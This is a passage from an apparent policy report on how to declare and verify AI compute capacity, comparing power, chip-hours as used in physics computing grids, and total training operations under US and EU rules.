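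If the 100 megawatts are facility power, and the facility uses 1.4 watts for every watt of IT power, the H100 total drops to 49,200. A contract for "100 megawatts" that doesn't specify the chip or the type of power could therefore mean 49,000 or 121,000 H100-equivalents.

Power would be a poor substitute for TPP in the American remote-access rule. The rule lets a data centre provide covered companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence, which need about 1.1 megawatts. The same power would run 526 B200s, but the rule allows only 333. A regulator who set the limit in megawatts would have to lower it each time a new generation of chips was more efficient.

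Existing data centres differ in computing per megawatt as much as the chips in the table do. The largest by power is Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, at 946 megawatts, but more computing, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents compared with New Carlisle's 818,000. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about two-fifths as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2.

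The ratio of computing power to electrical power can also change at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028, electrical power at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while computing power rises four and a half times. An inspector who relied on the electricity supply would miss most of the growth in computing power.

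### What an outsider can measure

The best reason to declare capacity in power is that a provider can't easily hide how much power it uses. A data centre on the public grid has a meter, and the electricity company keeps its own record of what it delivered. The size of the site's substation also limits how much power it can draw from the grid. Some sites run on their own gas turbines, so the electricity company's records would understate their use. In the United States, though, both turbines and diesel backup generators need air-quality permits, and the permits for diesel generators usually list how many there are and how much power each can supply.

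Cooling is visible from above. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and most large AI data centres get rid of it with rows of fans on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its survey of data centres uses satellite images to count the cooling units and measure their fans, and then applies this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

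The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for the building's size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*,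 Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so an inspectorate that wanted to repeat the work would also need to train its own image analysts.

These methods can detect a provider that declares 100 megawatts and runs 300, but they can't confirm a declaration to within 10%. They work best for very large sites. As of December 3, 2026, the survey covered an estimated 46% of the world's running AI compute, with an interval of 30% to 79%. It is missing many data centres under 100 megawatts, and a tenant could rent space in several of them.

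Power readings also can't show who the tenants are. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. The buildings, fans and grid connections did not have to change, so if SpaceX had kept the contract secret, satellite images would not have shown that one of its competitors was using the chips. An auditor needs the provider's assignment records to divide a site's power among tenants, and those records already list the chips.

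### Contracted and running capacity

A tenant may also contract for far more power than it can use. By April 2026 OpenAI had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes this capacity as covered by signed contracts. Four months earlier, OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts.

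Most of the difference is capacity in buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* covers seven American sites in the Stargate programme, which together are planned to have over 9 gigawatts of capacity. The most advanced, in Abilene, Texas, was running at about 600 megawatts and has since reached 824 megawatts of IT power. If OpenAI had declared its contracts as reserved capacity in April, a verifier would have looked for several gigawatts of hardware that hadn't been installed yet.

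A declaration in megawatts therefore needs two figures: the power under contract and the power available to the tenant on the date of the declaration. The contracted figure gives advance notice of future capacity, but only the available figure can be compared with the chips installed in a building.

Even finished data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A tenant with 100 megawatts of chips may therefore produce a meter reading of only 70 megawatts, and an auditor who compares that reading with the declaration would wrongly conclude that almost a third of the chips were missing. The highest reading over several months is a better guide to capacity.

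### One chip in two datasets

Epoch AI avoids counting a rented chip twice by keeping separate datasets for owners and users. When a developer uses a cloud company's chips, the owner dataset lists them under the cloud company, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and the user dataset lists them under the developer. For example, a Google chip that Anthropic rents is part of Google's total in the owner dataset and Anthropic's total in the user dataset. Epoch AI also leaves it out of the total for Google DeepMind, Google's AI developer.

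The same rule applies when a company rents chips and then rents them out again, as Microsoft does with some chips from smaller providers. The owner dataset counts these chips under the smaller provider and the user dataset counts them under the final customer, so neither counts them under Microsoft. Each dataset can be added up separately, but adding the two together would count rented chips twice.

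The totals don't match, partly because the datasets count chips at different times. The owner dataset mostly counts a chip when its maker records the sale, and the user dataset counts it once it is available in a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The difference is more than twice OpenAI's capacity. CoreWeave owned an estimated 852,000 H100-equivalents at that point, of which 781,000 were running.

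The user dataset is also incomplete. The five developers it covers account for about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which leaves roughly half to two-thirds of the running compute without a named user. On the owner side, about a quarter of Nvidia's chips are listed under "Other".

Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figures probably exclude the chips used for this. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in a similar way, but Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. Two developers with the same technical arrangement can therefore have different totals because their contracts differ. A rule for declarations would have to choose one treatment for both.

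The two datasets are also less useful as a check on each other than they appear. Epoch AI calculates the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs by estimating each developer's share of the chips its parent company owns. If the figure for the parent company is too high, the developer's figure will be too high as well, and the two will still agree.

The sources for OpenAI are more independent, but they can't be checked provider by provider. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave each own and how many OpenAI uses in total, but not how many OpenAI rents from each of them. If CoreWeave had rented out more chips than it declared, neither dataset would show it. A verifier would need to know how many chips each tenant rents from each provider, and only the companies have those figures.

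## Scientific computing grids: chip-hours across unlike machines

Chip-hours account for duration, which TPP and megawatts leave out, but an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. Physicists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they share machines that universities and laboratories bought in different years, and every institution wants credit for what it contributes.

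The IceCube Neutrino Observatory, which uses a particle detector in the ice at the South Pole, measured how much work a GPU-hour delivers on each of 14 GPU models. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at the physics laboratory CERN, has converted computer time into a common unit for most of its history.

### What a GPU-hour was worth to IceCube

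IceCube uses GPUs to simulate how light travels through the ice around its detector. The work comes in thousands of independent jobs, so the number of jobs a GPU finishes in a day is a good measure of its usefulness. In *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting*, Sfiligoi, Schultz and colleagues (2022) timed real jobs on an academic cluster and on GPUs rented from Google. They ran a precise simulation, which takes one to twelve hours per job, and a rougher one, which usually takes less than half an hour.

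The table gives the results of the precise simulation for seven of the models, each running enough jobs at once to reach its best rate. A core is one of the small arithmetic units inside a GPU.

| GPU | Cores | Jobs per day | Jobs per day per 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro M8000 | 1,664 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GTX 1080 | 2,560 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| T4 | 2,560 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| V100 | 5,120 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
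| A40 | 10,752 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| RTX 3090 | 10,496 | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| A100 (SXM) | 6,912 | 23.2 | 3.4 |

An institution contributing an M8000 and one contributing an A100 would each have reported 24 GPU-hours a day, although the A100 did more than ten times as much work. Throughput on the quick simulation varied similarly, from 1.9 to 19.3 jobs an hour.

The old chips were good value, so waiting for them to disappear would not have solved the problem. Google charged $0.91 a day for an interruptible K80, one of the slowest models in the study, and $17.76 for a V100, which ran the quick simulation only about four times as fast.

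The rest of the server also affected speed. An A100 running one precise job at a time had a throughput of 19.3 jobs a day on the academic cluster but only 11.8 at Google. The academic cluster paired its A100s with faster CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare each photon before the GPU traces its path. A conversion factor based on the GPU alone would not account for this difference.

### Counting a shared GPU

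A single job often can't keep a fast GPU busy. On the quick simulation, one of Google's A100s finished 4.3 jobs an hour running them one at a time and 19.3 running seven at once. One job at a time was enough to keep a K80 busy.

Sharing a GPU among jobs inflates GPU-hours, just as it inflates chip counts, if the accounting system records a whole GPU for each job. To avoid this, the provider has to know each job's share of the GPU.

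Partition sizes are easy to find when the provider divides the chip in hardware, as NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature does, because each job can read how many cores it has. But the seven smallest partitions of an A100 have 896 cores each, or 6,272 of the chip's 6,912 in total. About 9% of the cores are assigned to no tenant, so an auditor who added up the tenants' cores would undercount every partitioned chip.

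With software sharing, jobs take turns or run side by side without a fixed share of the GPU. Sfiligoi and colleagues knew of no standard way to tell a job how much of the GPU it had. Physicists have continued to use software sharing anyway. *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications* (2025), for example, tests a software method as an alternative to fixed partitions on a cluster with 56 GPUs. For a declaration, the provider could split each chip's hours equally among the tenants using it, which would give the correct total even though each tenant's share would be rough.

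### GPU core-hours

Sfiligoi and colleagues proposed counting GPU core-hours, which are hours multiplied by the number of cores. Software can read the core count from the chip, so nobody has to run a benchmark. The number of jobs per thousand cores varied only about threefold between GPU models, compared with tenfold for jobs per GPU. The partitions of an A100 did about as much work per core as the whole chip.

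A threefold spread is still large. The A40 has 56% more cores than the A100 but finished fewer jobs, so core-hours would give more credit to the slower chip. IceCube avoids this in its accounts by benchmarking every new GPU model and scaling its hours accordingly. That is more accurate for IceCube, but a provider with many kinds of customers can't base its accounts on how fast each chip simulates photons in ice.

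Core counts still predict physics performance tolerably well for at least one newer chip, the L4, which NVIDIA released in 2023. The L4 has about 2.9 times as many cores as the T4. CMS, one of the LHC experiments, found that it does about 2.3 times as much of one kind of processing, according to figures quoted by Bouvet and Duflot (2026) in *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR*.

Core-hours work badly for AI. Most AI arithmetic runs on separate matrix units (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores), which the ordinary core count leaves out, and NVIDIA has increased the speed of these units much faster than the number of cores. A B200 has about 19,000 cores, 12% more than an H100's 16,896, but its peak 16-bit speed is 2.3 times as high. A tenant that replaced each H100 with a B200 would report 12% more core-hours but could do more than twice as much computing. Google's and Amazon's AI chips have no equivalent cores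 to count.

### Pledges and deliveries on the LHC grid

The LHC grid is much larger than IceCube's. It has more than 170 sites in over 40 countries, according to *HEP Benchmark Suite* (2024). CERN is Tier 0, large national centres are Tier 1, and universities and regional centres are mostly Tier 2. Each country contributes according to the size of its research community.

Money would be a poor measure of these contributions, because every country buys and runs its computers differently. The partners instead count the computing that each site delivers, as Giordano, Barbet and colleagues (2023), in *HEPScore*, explain:

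normalised time = processor time used × benchmark score

The benchmark score measures how fast a site's processors run physics software. Its unit was HS06 until 2023 and is now HS23. A core with a score of 10 delivers 10 HS23-hours for each hour it works. Most of the grid's processors are CPUs, so the raw unit is the core-hour, which corresponds to the chip-hour in AI.

A site pledges capacity in HS23 and later reports time in HS23-hours or HS23-years. Dividing the time delivered by the length of the period gives an average capacity to compare with the pledge. GridPP (2026), the British part of the grid, did this for the experiment LHCb at the UK's Tier 1 centre. LHCb's jobs had used 14,333 core-years in 0.60 of a year, on cores with an average score of 14.3:

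14,333 × 14.3 ÷ 0.60 = about 342,000 HS23

The pledge was 228,000, so the centre had delivered 50% more than it promised.

Software at each site measures processor time and sends the figures to a central database, and the grid's accounting team publishes the results every month. Twice a year the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group (2024), a panel of experts from the participating countries and CERN, reviews what the experiments used and what they want next. The group also examines the accounting records, and it found the experiments' information accurate.

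In 2023 the four main LHC experiments used 13.5 million HS23-years, 22% more than the year before. At a score of about 10 per core, that equals roughly 1.35 million cores running all year. The table shows two of the experiments, in thousands of HS23-years.

| Experiment and tier | Pledged | Used | Used as share of pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE, CERN | 541 | 660 | 122% |
| ALICE, Tier 1 | 506 | 446 | 88% |
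| ALICE, Tier 2 | 567 | 555 | 98% |
| ATLAS, CERN | 693 | 675 | 97% |
| ATLAS, Tier 1 | 1,462 | 1,613 | 110% |
| ATLAS, Tier 2 | 1,841 | 3,457 | 188% |

ALICE used only 88% of its Tier 1 pledge because it had less data to process there than expected. A verifier who receives only the hours used can't tell whether the remaining machines were idle or had never been installed.

A site's pledge can be much smaller than its installed capacity. The University of Bern cut its pledge for April 2026 to 1,000 HS23, or roughly a hundred cores, while it had about 8,000 cores online (UniBE, 2026). Purchase records are a better guide to the hardware. In its latest order, the UK's Tier 1 centre bought 26 servers rated at 11,034 HS23 each (Dewhurst, 2026). Together they add 286,884 HS23 of capacity, so they can deliver at most 286,884 HS23-years of work in a year.

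The totals don't always match, even among partners who trust one another. ATLAS used 7.9 million HS23-years in 2023 when all its unpledged machines are included, and CMS used 5.0 million. Adding the 1.7 million in ALICE's total brings the three experiments to 14.6 million, more than the 13.5 million reported for all four. The most likely explanation is that unpledged machines are counted differently across the figures.

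The grid also distinguishes between the time a core is assigned to a job and the time it spends working. The share of assigned time spent working, called CPU efficiency, was 62% for ALICE at Tier 2 sites in 2023 and above 85% for ATLAS on the grid. At ALICE's rate, 100 hours of assigned time could appear in the accounts as either 62 or 100 hours. Chip-hours avoid this ambiguity because they count only assigned time.

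### Running the benchmark and replacing it

In 2009 the grid adopted HS06, a set of programs from an industry benchmark suite that behaved much like the physics software of the time. That software later changed, and Valassi, Alef and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting of WLCG computing* that HS06 no longer represented it. The industry suite's newer version gave results too similar to those of HS06 to solve much, and every site would have had to buy a licence for it.

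The replacement, HEPScore23, uses the experiments' own software. A site runs seven programs that simulate or reconstruct particle collisions, three times each, and records how many collisions the server processes per second. The benchmark combines the results with equal weights. The procedure takes about three and a half hours on the reference server, and repeated runs agree to within 1%.

ATLAS and CMS each supplied two of the benchmark's programs and three other experiments supplied one each, so weighting the programs equally gives ATLAS and CMS more influence over the score. Giordano and colleagues report that other weightings made little difference. Treaty negotiators might argue for months over which programs to include and how to weight them, because a benchmark that favours one company's chips would change how much computing its customers appear to use.

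HEPScore23 came into use in April 2023. According to WLCG, the original plan was for sites to retest their existing machines and for the grid to convert its historical records with a separate factor for each site. The partners instead scaled the new benchmark so that the reference server had the same score in both units, and let every site carry its old scores over unchanged. EGI (2023), the European computing federation that hosts the accounting portal, expected the two benchmarks to coexist "for quite some time" and required each record to include the name of the benchmark used.

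Treating one HS06 as one HS23 made the change easy, but the conversion is exact only for machines like the reference server. Older servers tend to score lower on the new benchmark and newer ones higher. The UK's Tier 1 centre knew that most of its AMD servers would score slightly higher if retested, but saw no urgent need to retest them, according to Dewhurst (2023). Much of the capacity that the grid counted in HS23 in 2023 had therefore been measured in HS06 and relabelled. The link between the accounting system's central database and its portal was still unfinished in January 2024, nine months after the change, according to WLCG's *HEPscore accounting deployment update* (2024).

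### Checking the declared scores

For years nobody could directly check the scores that sites declared. ATLAS then began sending the benchmark to the sites as an ordinary job every four hours. *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (Szczepanek, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports 187,045 results collected this way, using 0.06% of the total computing time. Declared and measured speed differed by more than 25% at 32% of the 72 sites with enough data to compare them.

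Most of the causes of the discrepancies were mundane. One site was still using processors from 2012, which the one-to-one conversion overvalued. Another had added faster servers without updating its score, and a group of machines with ARM processors ran at nearly twice its declared speed. Administrators had set up 80% of the job queues by copying existing ones, and half had inherited the old queue's score. Server load explained only part of the discrepancies.

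The errors largely cancelled out, with measured performance across all the sites 6% higher than declared. That is reassuring for the grid's total, but not for an experiment that depends on a site with an inaccurate score. A regulator who checks individual tenants would have the same problem.

Records of raw time can be wrong too. *ALICE-USA Computing Project Status Report* (Chakaberia, 2026) compares two systems' counts of the same month's work at American sites. At Oak Ridge, the counts were within 5% of each other. At Berkeley, which does much of its ALICE work on a shared cluster, the experiment's monitoring system recorded 10.7 million core-hours and the grid's accounting system recorded 33.5 million. The United States had delivered either 166% or 426% of its obligation, depending on which system was right. The conversion factors were essentially the same, so the difference came from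 the recorded hours.

The grid's accounting software dates from 2006, and its replacement should make both kinds of error easier to find. Corbett (2026), in *Accounting plans for the ENSURE project*, expects sites to be able to validate their data monthly from 2028. The developers plan to connect the system to the experiments' accounts in 2029, so that the supplier's record of each job can be checked against the customer's.

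### Clouds and GPUs

Cloud computing doesn't fit the grid's system of pledges. A site pledges steady capacity for a set period and is expected to accept any type of job, whereas a physicist usually rents from a cloud for a few weeks. Barreiro Megino, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint*, explain that the experiments mostly treat such capacity as a welcome extra and leave it out of their plans.

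Clouds are also awkward to benchmark, because a provider may use several CPU models for the same product and hide which one a customer has, so it is unclear which score to apply. Some cloud jobs also bypass the software that measures processor time at grid sites, so the experiment has to report them another way. Hidden chip models are less of a problem in AI rentals, because customers usually choose the GPU type and pay a price that depends on it.

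The grid has even more trouble with GPUs. *WLCG Workshop on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Smirnova, Di Girolamo and Letts, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no LHC experiment was ready to request or accept pledges of GPUs. The benchmark and the accounting need to be in place by summer 2028, in time for the collider's next run in 2030.

A GPU's score depends heavily on how much of the physics software can use it. ALICE runs 50–60% of its main offline processing on GPUs and gets a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times. Its optimistic target is to run 80% on GPUs and reach a speedup of 5 times. That software update would make the same GPU worth about twice as much to ALICE, and a benchmark based on the old software would undervalue it.

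Scores also differ between applications. CMS rates a T4 at about 1,400 HS23 and an L4 at 3,200, but only for the software that selects which collisions to keep. The benchmark's developers are therefore testing several kinds of program. In *GPU Benchmarking for HEP Workloads*, Darmora and Hofsaess ran three on A100s and H100s. Two use only the GPU, and the third also needs the CPU. Their results contribute to a wider effort to work out how to fully load a multi-GPU server, which is necessary before the server can be scored.

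### Raw and normalised hours in a declaration

Raw chip-hours are easier to audit because billing records already show which chips a tenant had and when. But a limit on chip-hours rewards tenants for switching to faster chips, which perform more operations per hour.

Normalised chip-hours remove most of this reward, but someone has to maintain the conversion factors. The simplest factor is the chip's peak speed or TPP, although peak speed doesn't suit every kind of work. The A100's 16-bit matrix peak is 2.5 times the V100's, yet the A100 finished only 1.4 to 1.7 times as many of IceCube's precise jobs. The error should be smaller for AI software, which makes much better use of the matrix units. A factor based on AI benchmarks could be more accurate still, but it would need agreement on which models to test with, and new tests whenever chips or software changed.

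A central table with one factor per chip model would have prevented many of the errors that ATLAS found, because administrators could not have copied an old score onto new machines. The body maintaining the table would have to add each new chip before providers rented it out. It would also need a rule for revising factors, since a correction could push a tenant over its limit.

Declarations should therefore list the raw hours for each chip model and leave the conversion to the verifier. If a conversion factor turns out to be wrong, the verifier can then recalculate every past declaration without going back to the provider. The grid's database keeps processor time and benchmark scores separately, but the score is an average for the whole site, weighted by the number of servers of each type. Suppose half of a site's servers score 10 per core and the other half 20. The site's average is 15,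 so a customer that uses only the fast servers is recorded as using a quarter less computing than it does. Site averages are good enough for comparing countries, but limiting individual tenants or matching a mixed fleet to an inventory requires the hours for each model.

The grid is an imperfect comparison for a treaty because its partners have little reason to hide computing. A country gets credit for what it delivers, so one tempted to cheat would overstate its contribution. The experiments want the capacity they were promised and keep their own job records, so each side has a reason to catch the other's mistakes. Under a cap on AI compute, the provider and the tenant might both prefer a low figure, and neither would have a reason to correct it. The grid's errors are best read as the minimum to expect from honest operators.

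A treaty inspectorate could still use ATLAS's method by renting chips anonymously, running a benchmark on them and comparing the result with the declared model. This would expose a provider that rented out B200s and declared them as H100s, unless the provider recognised the inspectors and gave them real H100s. The inspectors would learn nothing about chips that the provider never offered them, or about hours that it left out of another tenant's account.

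## Training-run thresholds: declaring total operations

Even after normalisation, a chip-hour counts an idle chip the same as a busy one. Of the three units, only operations performed measures the computing done, and since 2023 both the United States and the European Union have written it into law. They applied it to training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and left developers to do most of the counting.

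### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster they acquired or possessed with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. All these figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

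The order therefore used a total for developers and a rate for owners of hardware. This was sensible because an owner can state a cluster's peak speed before anyone has trained a model on it. A cluster at the hardware threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would take 29 days to reach the developers' threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The order did not specify which number format to use when measuring peak speed. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, but only 50,500 at 8 bits. The ratio is larger for the Rubin generation, which needs 25,000 chips at 16 bits and about 5,700 at 8 bits.

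### The proposed rule for compute providers

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A run could therefore pass the first threshold and still go unreported. For example, 80,000 H100s computing at 16 bits fall below the cluster threshold, but at 40% utilisation they perform 10²⁶ operations in 37 days.

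The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), in January 2024. It would have required providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report transactions that "could result in the training of" a covered model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The executive order also called for foreign resellers to report such customers to the American provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce.

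Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, pointed out that the providers themselves would have to determine whether a customer might be training such a model. A provider knows who the customer is, which chips it has and for how long. To apply a threshold in operations, it would also need to know:

- whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one
- the utilisation and the number format
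- whether chips at another provider are working on the same run
- how long the run will continue

The word "could" would have let a provider avoid some of these questions by assuming that rented chips ran at full speed. An H100 needs 28 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations at full 16-bit speed, and 14 million at full 8-bit speed. A cautious provider would have reported every foreign rental above 14 million H100-hours, although a typical 16-bit run of that size takes about 70 million. In practice, the threshold would have been measured in chip-hours, and many of the reports would have concerned customers who had not done a training run of that size.

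The proposal also left Commerce to set the technical criteria for a covered model later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on the definitions of several AI terms, so providers had to respond without knowing how many of their customers the rule would cover. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "grave concerns" and "fatal flaws", and warned of harm to users who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. The privacy objection has some merit for AI training, because the surest way for a provider to identify a training run is to look at the tenant's software, which many tenants pay it to keep private.

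The rule seems to have gone no further. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, two months after the executive order behind its AI provisions was revoked. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned to the subject in November 2026 with the remote-access rule, which also aims to stop certain foreign companies from training advanced models. This time it set the threshold in aggregate TPP, which a provider can calculate without knowing anything about a training run.

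### The EU threshold and its two counting methods

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the former American one and remains in force. A company whose model passes it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Act calls this company the model's "provider", but it is normally the developer and need not own any chips. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

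An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count operations. The Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. The margin matters for models near the threshold, since a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations is within the margin even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵.

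The annex describes two methods. The hardware-based method uses the formula that links the three units: chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds. If the developer uses several types or generations of chip, the peak speed is an average, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model requires. For many language models, the annex gives an approximation:

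C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

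The approximation omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the text's length. The Commission treats this work as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once, a condition that practically every language model meets. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite for the formula has a much stricter condition, which uses the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of its parameter count. For a model with a width of 16,384, the omitted work is about 4% of the formula's total when the texts are 8,000 tokens long, but about two-thirds when they are 128,000 tokens long.

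### One run counted both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta also reported that the model took 30.84 million H100-hours. With the dense 16-bit peak and 40% utilisation, near the middle of the range that Meta published, the hardware-based method gives:

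30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The second figure is about 16% higher, which is well within the permitted error. Both figures are far above the threshold. Interruptions probably explain much of the difference, because the chip-hours include time when the job had stopped. If the job was stopped for a tenth of the time, the hardware-based figure would fall to just under 4.0 × 10²⁵.

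The hardware-based method is much less reliable when the utilisation is a guess. One of the European Commission's examples in the annex is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the other formula, the developer would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as for any other language model in the annex. Probably the true utilisation was far below 50% or the chip-hours included other work.

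### Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. The table shows how switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would change a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. It assumes no interruptions, 40% of the chips' peak throughput in each format and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
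| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 1,979 |
| Duration | 69 days | 35 days |
| Chip-hours | 26.7 million | 13.3 million |
| Cost | $53 million | $27 million |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Training in an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one in theory halves the time and the bill, but the number of operations stays the same because it depends on the model and its data. Real savings are smaller, because developers usually keep some steps at higher precision and the network between the chips gets no faster. The unchanged count suits a law about models, because a developer can't get under the threshold by choosing a shorter format. If the 8-bit model turns out about as capable as the 16-bit one, the law should treat them alike.

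For a compute provider it is a problem, because the number format is a setting in the tenant's own software.

### What counts toward the total

A developer also has to decide which compute to count toward the run's total. The European Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but its guidelines allow several exceptions.

| Computing | Counts toward 10²⁵? |
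|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
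| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the operations used to generate all 100.

Distillation means training a model to imitate another, usually larger one, called the parent. Leaving out the parent's training favours the developer, since much of the smaller model's ability may come from it. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train an unreleased parent, distil it into a smaller model using 5 × 10²⁴, and count only the smaller figure plus any operations used for private synthetic data.

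Because of the memory exception, the declared total can be lower than the number of operations the chips performed. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If a developer repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the six the developer has to declare.

### The threshold in 2026

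The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) makes no changes between Article 50 and Article 56, so the threshold in Article 51 is unchanged.

The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. An internal Commission note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within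 months. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

There is also no technical standard for counting operations. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### A run is not a rental

Total operations suit a training run because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data, and can calculate the total before renting any chips. A rental comes with no such plan. Suppose a tenant rents 16,000 H100s for a year and runs them at 40% utilisation, for a total of 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The tenant may have trained one model well above the old American threshold, or 25 models of 8 × 10²⁴ operations each, all below the European one, or it may have trained nothing and spent the year answering users' questions. The provider's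 records of chips and hours could look the same in all three cases.

One run can also use several rentals, and only the developer can add up their operations. If a developer divides a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations equally among four providers, each supplies 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold. A developer can also split the stages of training, generating synthetic data with one provider, pre-training with a second and fine-tuning with a third.

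Even a small rental can push a model over a training threshold. A developer with a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations could cross 10²⁵ by renting 200 H100s for a month of further training. The provider would see a minor customer using about 144,000 chip-hours.

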